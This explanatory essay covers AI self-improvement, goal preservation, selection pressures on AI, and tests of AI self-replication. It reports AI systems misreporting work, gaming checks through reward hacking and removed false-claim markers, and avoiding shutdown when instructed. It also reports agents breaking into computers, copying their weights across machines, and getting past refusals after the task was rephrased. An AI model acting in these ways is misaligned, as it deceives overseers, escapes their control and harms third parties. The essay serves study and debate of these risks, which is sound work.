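An AI system can also help build the model that will replace it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent in which Gemini models propose changes to a program and automatic tests score the results. An evolutionary algorithm then selects which programs to give the models in the next round. People define the problem and the tests, and the Gemini models do not change during the search.

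AlphaEvolve found a faster way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The difference between the two figures is another example of Amdahl's law. If a 23% speed-up means that the operation runs 1.23 times as fast, it saves about 19% of its own time, so the operation must have taken up roughly a twentieth of the training:

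0.01 / (1 − 1 / 1.23) = 0.053

A 1% saving would shorten a 100-day training run by one day. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and it simplified a circuit for a future AI chip. These are the company's own figures, but a 1% saving is believable. A follow-up post, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the company now uses AlphaEvolve's algorithms across critical parts of its infrastructure.

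AlphaEvolve improved the training of the models it runs on. This is a feedback loop, but one cycle of it produced only a small gain. AlphaEvolve also works only on problems where a program can score the answer, which excludes deciding what a new model should be like or whether it is safe to release.

### How much AI research do AI systems lead?

AI developers have begun to publish figures on how much of their work their own models do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. The company found no sustained doubling of its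 pace of progress.

Amdahl's law makes that last finding less surprising. If 26% of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, the whole would speed up by:

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

Doubling the pace would require cutting the total time in half. This is only a rough guide, because a given share of the work may not take the same share of the time, and Claude also helps with tasks that people lead.

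OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. In an outside test of open-ended work, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents were given the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

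### Exact edits with unpredictable effects

A program can set any weight in a model to any value, but nobody knows in advance what most such changes would do. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues showed that researchers can sometimes find and change a single fact in a model, editing one so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Later work found that such edits often leave related facts unchanged, and that making many of them can damage the model. AI systems can therefore access their own parts more easily than people can, but their advantage in understanding those parts is much smaller.

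Scaffold code is easier to understand because people can read it, but it can also become hard to follow. Srikanth and colleagues found it unclear which parts of their final agent improved its performance and which were left over from earlier rounds.

Developers usually find out whether a change helps by testing it, which takes time and gives noisy results. Suppose an agent solves 40% of all tasks of a certain kind. Its score on a random sample of 60 will have a standard error of:

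√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) = 0.063

The score will often be off by 6 percentage points by chance, so a 2-point improvement would be almost impossible to detect. Comparing two versions with a standard error of 1 point would take about 4,800 tasks per version, if each were tested on a separate sample. In a self-modifying system, later changes build on any change accepted by mistake.

Testing changes to a model's weights is also slow. SEAL took 30 to 45 seconds to fine-tune and check a small model for each self-edit, so a round of 250 self-edits would take two to three hours if they ran one after another. A change to how a large model is trained from scratch could take months to evaluate.

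### Will the returns diminish?

The largest claims about self-modification depend on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. Genewein and colleagues describe hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as AI improves. Mathematically, such growth becomes infinite in a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff discussed this idea for AI in 1985.

A simple model shows what AI self-improvement depends on. Suppose AI does all the research, each doubling of its ability doubles the speed of research, and the first doubling takes 12 months. Improvements get harder to find, so each doubling needs more research than the one before.

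| Research needed for each doubling | Months for the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the previous one | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8 | 37 |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 |
| 3 times | 12, 18, 27, 41, 61 | 158 |

In the first row, progress accelerates, and any number of doublings takes at most 48 months in total. In the last row, progress slows even though the AI keeps getting better at research. The AI improves itself in all three cases, but only the first leads to an explosion.

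The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumption of sustained fast growth. He points out that good ideas usually become harder to find and that a single slow step can hold up the whole process. Physical limits also apply, and intelligence may grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. Computer chips are one of the best-known examples of ideas becoming harder to find. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in 2020 that continuing to double the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

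Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), accept that ideas get harder to find, but argue that automated research would also supply far more research effort. Progress would accelerate if effort grew faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and they think the history of software efficiency makes this plausible. Some software has had a lot of room to improve. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers could solve 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000, and better hardware only 1,000. But AI researchers made their past gains while their supply of chips for experiments was also growing, so extra research effort alone might achieve less.

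Thorstad's objection is strong against growth that continues indefinitely. Genewein and colleagues also expect growth in any finite system to level off in an S-shaped curve, and they say nobody knows where this would happen for AI research. The objection is weaker against a short burst like the one in the first row of the table, where AI ability becomes 32 times greater in about three years. That would matter a great deal even if progress then stopped.

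The experiments can't show whether self-improvement would accelerate or continue. AIDE² accepted its seven improvements at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, which shows no acceleration, but the same agent wrote the changes throughout. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, improved agents wrote the next changes, which helped, but 80 rounds with an unchanging model are too few to show whether the gains would continue.

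### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

A system that rewrites itself could also change what it is trying to achieve. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most systems with goals would try to prevent this. Such a system judges a possible change by its present goals, because it has no others to judge by. If U measures how well an outcome meets those goals, the system chooses the change m with the highest expected value:

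E[U(outcome after m)]

Suppose a system's goal is to collect books, and it expects to collect 100. A rewrite that doubles its speed without affecting its goal would bring the total to 200, so the system accepts it. Another rewrite would make it ten times faster but give it the goal of burning books. The new version would do very well by that goal, but the present system rejects the change because it evaluates rewrites only by how many books it would collect.

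Omohundro allowed some exceptions. A system might benefit from acquiring a real desire for revenge if others could see that desire and would be less likely to attack. Sotala describes another danger, wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it merely seems to be achieving its goals. An uploaded person might remove their grief by giving themselves the delusion that their dead friends are alive, and would then have no wish to correct it. Omohundro's argument would count against this if the person's goal was about the friends themselves, but not if it was only about how the person felt.

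The argument is convincing for a system that has definite goals and can predict the effects of a change. It is less clear how well it applies to language models. Developers do not write a formula for U into them, and whatever goals a model has must be spread across its weights and affected by its instructions.

### The Gödel machine and the difficulty of proof

Even a system that wants to keep its goals needs a way to check that a change will preserve them. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest method in 2003. His Gödel machine, a theoretical design, starts with a formal description of its hardware, its code, its surroundings and its goal. One part of the program searches for proofs about possible rewrites. The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that:

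expected value of rewriting now > expected value of continuing to search

The machine can rewrite any part of itself in this way, including the part that searches for proofs. It measures a rewrite's value by its existing goal, so a proven rewrite serves that goal if the formal description is correct.

Such proofs are almost impossible to obtain for useful AI systems. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, a seemingly useful change that could confuse the agent, depending on the task and how the model was trained. A proof would need to cover the behaviour of billions of weights in surroundings that nobody can describe completely.

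A system that acts only on what it can prove also faces a logical obstacle to building a successor that follows the same rule. It would first have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But a theorem published by Martin Löb in 1955 implies that a consistent formal system of ordinary strength can't prove this in general about its own proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. They found partial ways around it, but one of these requires each successor to use a slightly weaker formal system than its predecessor.

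The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore replaced proof with tests, which made self-modification practical but gave up the guarantee that proof provides. One of its experiments produced the coding agent, described in the previous section, that removed the markers for detecting false claims. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests do not measure properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment, a difference between what a system pursues and what people intended. In Lo and Zhao's model, more search in that case only produces the wrong behaviour sooner.

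### How goals could drift by accident

The opposing view to Omohundro's is that a system's goals may change regardless of its preferences. Training for one purpose often affects other behaviour. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning chatbots on ordinary, harmless examples made them more likely to follow harmful requests.

AIDE² is an example in the other direction. Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving its purpose, on programming tasks that weren't used for selection. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, although the system had never selected for this. They couldn't tell which rewrites caused the drop. A process that reduces reward hacking by accident could also increase it.

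Small risks add up over many changes. If each rewrite had a 99% chance of leaving a particular goal intact, and the risks were independent, the chance that the goal survived 100 rewrites would be:

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

A system could reduce the risk by modifying copies of itself and testing them intensively before adopting a change, as Sotala describes. Tests would catch large shifts more easily than small ones and could miss a change that appears only in unusual situations.

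Omohundro argues that a system has a reason to protect its goals, but it may not be able to. Both views could be right at different stages, with goals drifting in systems that can't predict the effects of their changes and becoming more stable in later systems that can. A system that valued its goals and knew it couldn't yet protect them might refuse to change its weights or build a successor, and make only edits it could check, such as notes and small changes to its scaffold.

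## Does natural selection act on AI systems?

Natural selection acts on any population whose members differ, pass on their differences and reproduce at different rates because of them. AI models meet all three conditions to some extent, although people make most of the copies and choose most of the changes. Researchers disagree about whether this selection will favour AI systems that act against human interests, and about how soon AI systems could evolve without people in charge.

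### The three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin stated these conditions in 1970, and Boudry and Friederich apply them to AI in *The Selfish Machine*. The conditions do not require DNA. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, describe a simple digital example in which a computer copies a data structure, changes parts of it at random and lets some versions leave more copies than others.

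| Condition | How AI models meet it | How they differ from living things |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Developers retrain, edit and merge models | Copying itself adds almost no variation |
| Inheritance | New versions often start from an older model's weights or code | Features also pass between unrelated models |
| Differential reproduction | People run more copies of models that do well | People usually decide what to copy |

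Living things get much of their new variation from copying errors. A copied model file that passes its checksum has no such errors, so a million copies have the same genotype, and selection among them can't produce anything new. Variation has to come from retraining, edits to the weights or scaffold, or recombination. Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) describes a form of recombination, an evolutionary method of merging models that improved a model's Japanese while preserving its strong English.

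An AI system might also look for the variation it needs. Stuff, a South African technology site, reports a suggestion that a language model could predict which functions would help it replicate, then find suitable code and add it to itself. Bacteria also take up ready-made genes, but they can't search for a particular one.

A system that can copy itself may still be unable to evolve. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, searched three billion random sequences in Avida, a digital world of short programs, and found 170 that could copy themselves. Most of these could evolve, but some could not.

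Populations can also meet Lewontin's conditions to different degrees. Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution involve small inherited changes and separate lines of descent. AI developers often make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from rival models, so AI development is a weak example of Darwinian evolution even where it satisfies the definition.

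*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022) argues that computers can't evolve into humans' successors unless they learn to replicate without any human help. Selection in general doesn't require this independence, since farm animals evolve while people control their breeding. But who controls reproduction strongly affects which traits selection favours.

### Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI

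Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between countries weakens safety measures. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. From this he concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they promote their own survival and spread with little regard for people.

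He illustrates this with companies that give their agents different rules. One tells its agent not to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has every option the first has, plus some unlawful ones, so it can sometimes earn more.

Suppose the best lawful option earns 100, and an unlawful one earns 150 with a 10% chance of a fine of 400. The expected value of breaking the law is:

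150 − 0.1 × 400 = 110

Companies that chose agents only by profit would prefer the unlawful one. If the fine were 600, the expected value would fall to 90 and the lawful agent would do better. Selection in a market therefore depends partly on laws and how well governments enforce them.

In Hendrycks's scenario, companies check their agents carefully at first, then reduce supervision after months without mistakes. Companies that keep people involved lose to faster rivals. Agents that seek power, or persuade people not to switch them off, become more common. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, and people lose influence over what later systems are like.

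Evolution can also produce altruism, for example between relatives or between animals that repeatedly help each other. Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms would make advanced AI systems treat people well. He adds that even if some developers build altruistic agents, less altruistic ones may outcompete them. He proposes designing agents' motivations carefully, limiting what agents can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

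### Why breeding can produce docile animals

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of natural selection partway through his argument. Lewontin's conditions cover both dog breeding and evolution in the wild, but the expectation of selfishness is based on selection in the wild. Breeders have often kept aggressive dogs from reproducing, which made many breeds gentle and obedient.

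Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider current AI systems domesticated because people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. They stress that a domesticated system can still be dangerous. For example, an army could select AI systems for lethality, as some breeders select dogs for aggression.

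Boudry and Friederich argue that deception can't explain how selfishness would evolve in AI systems. An intelligent system might pretend to be docile to avoid being weeded out, but it would already have to be selfish to do so. For natural selection to explain selfishness, the trait would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

This argument addresses only the claim that natural selection would create selfishness. Training could produce a harmful goal in another way, and selection might then preserve it. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave out arguments like Omohundro's, that a system would protect itself because doing so helps it achieve almost any goal. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing and competing without human supervision could pose a grave danger.

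### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish two ways AI systems could evolve. In the breeder scenario, people choose the selection criteria and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that current work on self-improving agents and on evolutionary searches for better prompts and models may soon make AI systems evolvable.

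*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, considers AI evolution risky even if people choose which systems reproduce, as breeders do with livestock. Livestock breeders selected traits that did not affect people's ability to control the animals' reproduction. Giving more milk, for example, does not make a cow better at opening gates. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could also make a system better at deceiving people and escaping their control.

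This argument depends on how capability and controllability vary together. Suppose developers keep the more capable half of their model variants, which pass on their traits in full. If capability follows a bell curve, the selected half is about 0.8 standard deviations more capable than the whole group. If the correlation between capability and controllability is r, average controllability changes in each round by:

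0.8 × r standard deviations

If r is 0, as with milk and opening gates, selection has no effect on controllability. If r is −0.1, controllability falls by 0.08 standard deviations per round, or by 0.8 over ten rounds if r and the amount of variation stay the same.

Developers could prevent this decline by selecting for both traits. If they add −r times the controllability score to the capability score, average controllability stays constant and capability rises by √(1 − r²) times as much as it would under selection for capability alone. They lose only 0.5% of the capability gain at r = −0.1 but 40% at r = −0.8, which developers in a competitive market might not accept. The real value of r is unknown, and the correction works only if developers can measure controllability accurately.

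In the ecosystem scenario, Müller and colleagues expect selfish replication to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even in simple systems. The Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates the behaviour of mammals. It also warns that imperfect attempts to control reproduction select for traits that evade control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

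Müller and colleagues propose restricting AI replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception becomes a disadvantage. Above all, they want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be centralised and complete.

### Programs that defeated their selection criteria

Computer experiments show how selection can favour traits the experimenter did not want. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 accounts of surprising results in digital evolution. Many involve a fitness function, a formula that scores each program and determines which ones reproduce.

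*The artificial life lesson* describes two results from GenProg, which repairs software by mutating the code and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. When researchers used it on a sorting program, it produced a version that returned an empty list. This passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared the program's output with a file containing the target output. GenProg produced a program that deleted the file and received a perfect score.

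Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to stop programs from evolving faster replication, so he measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise again. The programs had evolved to recognise the test's unchanging inputs and stop replicating when they received them, which let them avoid deletion.

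Ofria then made the test inputs random, like those in the main environment. Some programs evolved to use their speed-increasing abilities only part of the time, which let some of them pass the test and replicate faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any program that replicated faster than its ancestors.

In about 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray started a digital world called Tierra with a self-copying program of 80 instructions. The program's descendants competed for memory and processor time, with no fitness function to score them. Parasites of 45 instructions soon evolved. They had lost the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' code instead.

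These programs had no understanding of the experiments, so evading a test doesn't require intelligence or a wish to deceive. But the programs were tiny and went through far more generations than large AI models do, so the experiments are a better guide to prompts, scaffolds and small fine-tuned models, which developers can vary and test with little compute.

### The exchange between Boudry and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry

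Boudry accepts much of this analysis but thinks the danger is further away. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette, he notes that the breeder and ecosystem scenarios resemble his own distinction between domestication and blind evolution. The journal that published the original paper also ran a shorter version of his reply as a letter.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that as AI systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in a million tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks would have only about a 1% chance of revealing the fault, but if the model handled ten million tasks a day, it would fail about ten times daily.

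Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genes. This is a fair point about common faults, which both breeders and developers can notice. It is less convincing for rare faults, because a dangerous dog affects only the people near it, while a dangerous fault in a model is present in every copy.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that a deceptive AI agent could gain power over people and use it to gain the ability to replicate with inherited variation. Boudry says that AI systems only appear to deceive. In biology, deception helps an organism or its genes to reproduce, but how well a deployed model deceives anyone has no effect on its future copies.

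Boudry is probably right about most individual conversations. But developers keep and build on models that users rate highly and that score well on tests, so deception that raised those ratings or scores could affect which models have successors. AI agents can also do harm without any interest in reproducing. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. It found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

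Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that delaying a useful technology can also cause harm, and cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops as examples. He is more open to a narrower principle that covers irreversible catastrophes.

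In comments on his blog, Boudry calls computer viruses and worms a natural experiment. They have spread since the 1980s without taking over the internet, and he expects the security industry to contain feral AI systems in the same way. But Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses have no source of inherited variation. Viruses are therefore good evidence that people can contain self-spreading software, but weak evidence about software that evolves.

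The two sides disagree less in practice than their argument suggests, since Boudry supports the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Müller and colleagues want regulation now because experiments have already shown that AI systems have some ability to self-replicate, while Boudry thinks current systems are firmly under human control.

### Measuring the risk of evolution

Regulators would need a way to recognise when AI systems are becoming evolvable. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing the whole system around a model for five properties:

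- It can replicate or create new instances by itself.
- Its prompts, memories, code or other features persist in later versions.
- It can produce variation, for example through fine-tuning, merging or rewriting its code.
- Rewards, benchmarks, markets or other pressures favour some variants over others.
- It has access to an outside environment, such as the internet or cloud computers.

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, which show where each variant's prompts, memories, tools and model components came from. They would also forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. Operators would have to be able to revoke every variant, and would have to test in advance that they could shut it down.

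These rules are more specific than a general warning, but most are yes-or-no conditions and don't measure how close a system is to uncontrolled evolution. One possible measure, borrowed from the study of epidemics, is R, the average number of further copies that each unauthorised copy makes before defenders remove it. If R is below 1, a single escape leads on average to a total of:

1 / (1 − R) copies

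That is 2 copies if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the number of copies can keep growing until no more computers are available or defenders improve their methods.

Suppose there are 1,000 escapes a year, and each copy has a one-in-100,000 chance of acquiring a change that lets it avoid removal. At R = 0.5, the chance that such a copy appears within a year is about 2%. At R = 0.9, it is about 10%. Even imperfect control can therefore make runaway evolution unlikely, although the risk adds up over time. The calculation assumes random changes, but a capable agent that deliberately looked for a way around the controls might find one much sooner.

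### Could humans and AI evolve together?

Selection could also act on people and AI systems as pairs. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, compares this with the origin of complex cells, which arose when two free-living microbes merged. He imagines a society that requires everyone to carry an AI device and copies the parents' algorithms to each child's device. Children would then inherit both genes and software, and combinations that led to more children would become more common.

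Rainey supports the general idea with an experiment on red and green bacteria. When his colleagues chose communities at random to found the next generation, the faster-growing green bacteria took over. When they chose the communities with the most even mixture, selection between groups overcame the green bacteria's advantage, and both colours survived for all 35 rounds.

This process could make humans and AI more dependent on each other, and Rainey worries that someone could manipulate it maliciously. It would also be slow, because selection on pairs could proceed only as fast as people have children.

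### The theory of substrate-needs convergence

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that selection would eventually make any self-sufficient AI system fatal to humans, whatever goals people gave it. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to their theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it. AGI in this theory means a machine ecosystem that can maintain itself indefinitely without people.

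In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen argues that a self-sufficient system has to replace its parts as they wear out and run the mines and factories that supply the replacements. Its hardware and code change over time, and every part affects its surroundings in many small ways. Parts whose effects help to maintain or reproduce them become more common, even if nobody planned those effects.

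Ellen next argues that machines need different conditions from living things. Chip makers melt silicon at over 1,400 °C, and chips compute best when cold, but the human body survives only in a narrow temperature range. Machines could measure and control temperature, but he argues that they could not control the countless subtler effects of their parts, so selection would gradually move the environment towards what machines need and away from what people need. He reports Landry's estimate that this would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years.

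The first step is reasonable for a system that truly sustains itself, though no such system exists. The claim about conflicting needs is weaker. Industry already keeps molten silicon inside furnaces while people live nearby, so different needs don't have to make the whole planet uninhabitable. It is easier to defend the claim that machines that kept expanding could take land, energy and water that people need, which the Centre for Ecological Research also warns about.

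### Can error correction prevent harmful selection?

A commenter on Ellen's post objected that a superintelligent AI could protect its software with checksums and have its copies constantly inspect one another. For random damage to stored files, this objection is convincing. A damaged file has a 1-in-10⁷⁷ chance of passing a 256-bit checksum, so even among 10³⁸ damaged copies the expected number to pass would be:

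10³⁸ / 10⁷⁷ = 10⁻³⁹

Ellen replies that correcting flipped bits is much simpler than correcting a neural network's false beliefs or the combined effects of many factories. Checksums can't show whether a program's effects are harmless, or which changes a system that keeps learning should accept. Error correction therefore removes only one source of variation.

Ellen also argues that correction favours whatever it fails to detect. If a system removes every harmful variant it can find, the ones that remain are those it can't. Ofria's first two tests had this result. But a control doesn't have to catch every variant. If a harmful variant leaves 5% more copies than the normal version, and the system removes 5% of these variants each generation, their relative growth is:

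1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975

The variant slowly becomes rarer. Ellen needs variants that gain an advantage while almost entirely escaping detection. Ofria's final method suggests how to look for them, because a variant can't spread without leaving more copies, and a system can count copies even if the cause of the increase is unknown. But Ofria could observe every program in a small digital world. A planet-wide industry would be much harder to monitor, and many of its harmful effects might not involve an obvious increase in any one part.

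### Can planning outrun selection?

The same commenter argued that intelligent engineering works much faster than selection. In the earlier example, a gene variant with a 5% advantage took 283 generations to spread. Ellen expects machines to reproduce their hardware parts within days to months, so a variant with the same advantage would take between about nine months and 24 years to spread. An AI system that noticed the change could redesign the part before the variant took over.

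Ellen answers that selection is more comprehensive than design. Engineers invented the camera much faster than evolution produced the eye, but a camera can't heal or clean itself. Selection acts on every physical effect that influences reproduction, including those no designer has considered. This is a good reason to expect unplanned side effects, but it doesn't show that a planning system could never find and correct the important ones.

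The commenter also suggested that a well-aligned AI, meaning one that shares human interests, could move its industry to other planets or shut itself down if it found that the theory was true. Ellen says this assumes that an AI system could remain aligned under selection, which he denies. He is right that the suggestion doesn't prove such a system is possible. But he claims that extinction is inevitable, so he has to show that no form of control could work. The limits on control that he describes make failure plausible, but they don't prove that it is certain.

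## Can AI systems copy themselves without human help?

The ecosystem scenario depends on AI systems that can copy themselves without human help. In tests, several models can do this when researchers tell them to and provide computers that are open or easy to break into. But news coverage up to late November 2026 contains no confirmed case of a model copying its weights to other computers outside a test.

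### What self-replication takes

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests for this ability, divides self-replication into four parts:

- Obtaining the weights, if necessary by getting them past security measures.
- Obtaining money or computing power for the new copy.
- Installing the copy on another machine so that it runs.
- Keeping it running and out of human control for a long time.

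Obtaining the weights is trivial for an open-weight model, but the weights of models such as GPT and Claude stay on company-controlled servers.

RepliBench uses 20 families of tasks to test separately the abilities a model would need to copy itself without human help. The institute's summary gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in its text and 86 in a caption. In one task a model has to open an account with a cloud provider, and in another it has to pass an identity check with a fabricated photograph. The tasks use simulated services instead of real companies where possible.

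The institute tested seven models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when it faced only the hardest versions. This score, called pass@10, counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so it is fairly generous. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, a score of 50% requires only:

p = 1 − 0.5^(1/10) = 0.067

A model that fails 93% of the time can therefore reach 50%. All the models failed the identity check. They also struggled to get past realistic protection of the weights and to set up copies that would keep running.

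The institute designed RepliBench mainly to show when a model can't copy itself, since a model that fails at the component tasks will probably fail at the full process. This inference holds only if the model tries to do the tasks. Some models reported finishing tasks on which they had taken no action, and others identified their environment as a simulation and refused to continue. Researchers have to read the records closely to tell a model that avoids a task from one that can't do it.

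### How quickly the parts have improved

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) tracks performance on 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. The institute considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they must complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing.

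Steady progress on the parts can produce a sudden change in the whole. Suppose each of the four parts succeeds independently with the same probability. At 5% and at 60%, the chance that all four succeed is:

0.05⁴ = 0.000006

0.6⁴ = 0.13

The success rate for each part rises 12-fold, but the rate for the whole sequence rises about 20,000-fold, from 1 in 160,000 to about 1 in 8. Real attempts don't follow this calculation exactly, because a model can often retry a step that fails.

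### The Fudan University experiment

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the whole installation process. An attempt counted as successful only if the system's copy ran on another device, had the same functions as the original and didn't depend on it. The system had to transfer its weights and scaffold, install any missing software and start both parts. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, chose models with downloadable weights. A copied scaffold that still called a model on OpenAI's servers would stop working when OpenAI switched that model off.

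Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The smallest successful model had 14 billion weights and succeeded once, and one with 123 billion succeeded seven times. Ten attempts are too few to measure these rates precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45% for the smaller model, and from 35% to 93% for the larger one. The pattern across all 32 systems is better evidence that more capable models replicate more often.

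OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own, generally stronger models on similar tasks, and the models could do only a few of them. Pan and colleagues suggest that differences in the scaffold matter, and they published theirs so that others could check. But their setting was also easy. The systems already had access to the target, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, and the "devices" were virtual machines on one physical server. The systems therefore didn't have to steal their weights, find a computer of their own or hide from anyone.

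Pan and colleagues also saw systems copy themselves to machines with missing software or too little disk space, and avoid being shut down. In the shutdown test, the researchers had told the system to avoid shutdown, so its success is evidence that it can do so, but not that it would try without being told.

### The Palisade experiment

Air and colleagues, at the research organisation Palisade, added the step of breaking into the target. They gave an agent a single instruction to take over another machine and install a working copy of a model there. The target ran a web application in which the researchers had planted one simple security flaw, and the agent had to find it without help. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered a request.

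The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT can't access theirs, so the researchers had them install a Qwen model instead.

| Model | Weights it copied | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 13% | 13% |
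| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% | 72.5% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring ability. Refusals also offer limited protection, because Air and colleagues could often avoid them by describing the task differently, and anyone with an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

Older models had the most trouble with installation. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took over the target in all 36 attempts but transferred the weights in only eight and got a copy working in two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, took over the target in 35 of 36 attempts and got a copy working in 29. Almost all of the improvement came after the break-in, which fits the institute's finding that models were weakest at the later stages, although the planted flaws made the break-in unusually easy.

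The copies could also make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and took 2 hours and 41 minutes to spread to three more, in the United States, Finland and India. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. The researchers had prepared all the machines and arranged for each copy to find the next target under the same name.

That is about 54 minutes per copy. If every copy made another at this pace, there would be more than 100 million after a day, but they would run out of poorly protected servers with suitable chips long before that.

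In a longer series of tests, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The copies had the same weights as the original, so the decline probably reflects different targets and differences in how the copies were running. A copy that succeeds in 6% of attempts must make about 17 attempts before defenders remove it to leave one successor on average (an R of 1 in epidemic terms), compared with about three attempts at a 33% success rate.

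Only the Qwen results show a model reproducing itself. Opus 4.6 leaves behind a Qwen model, so its 81% figure doesn't apply to later generations, which would attack the next machine with Qwen's abilities.

Companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules as AI systems have become better at it. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy at first treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

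### Copying onto cheap devices

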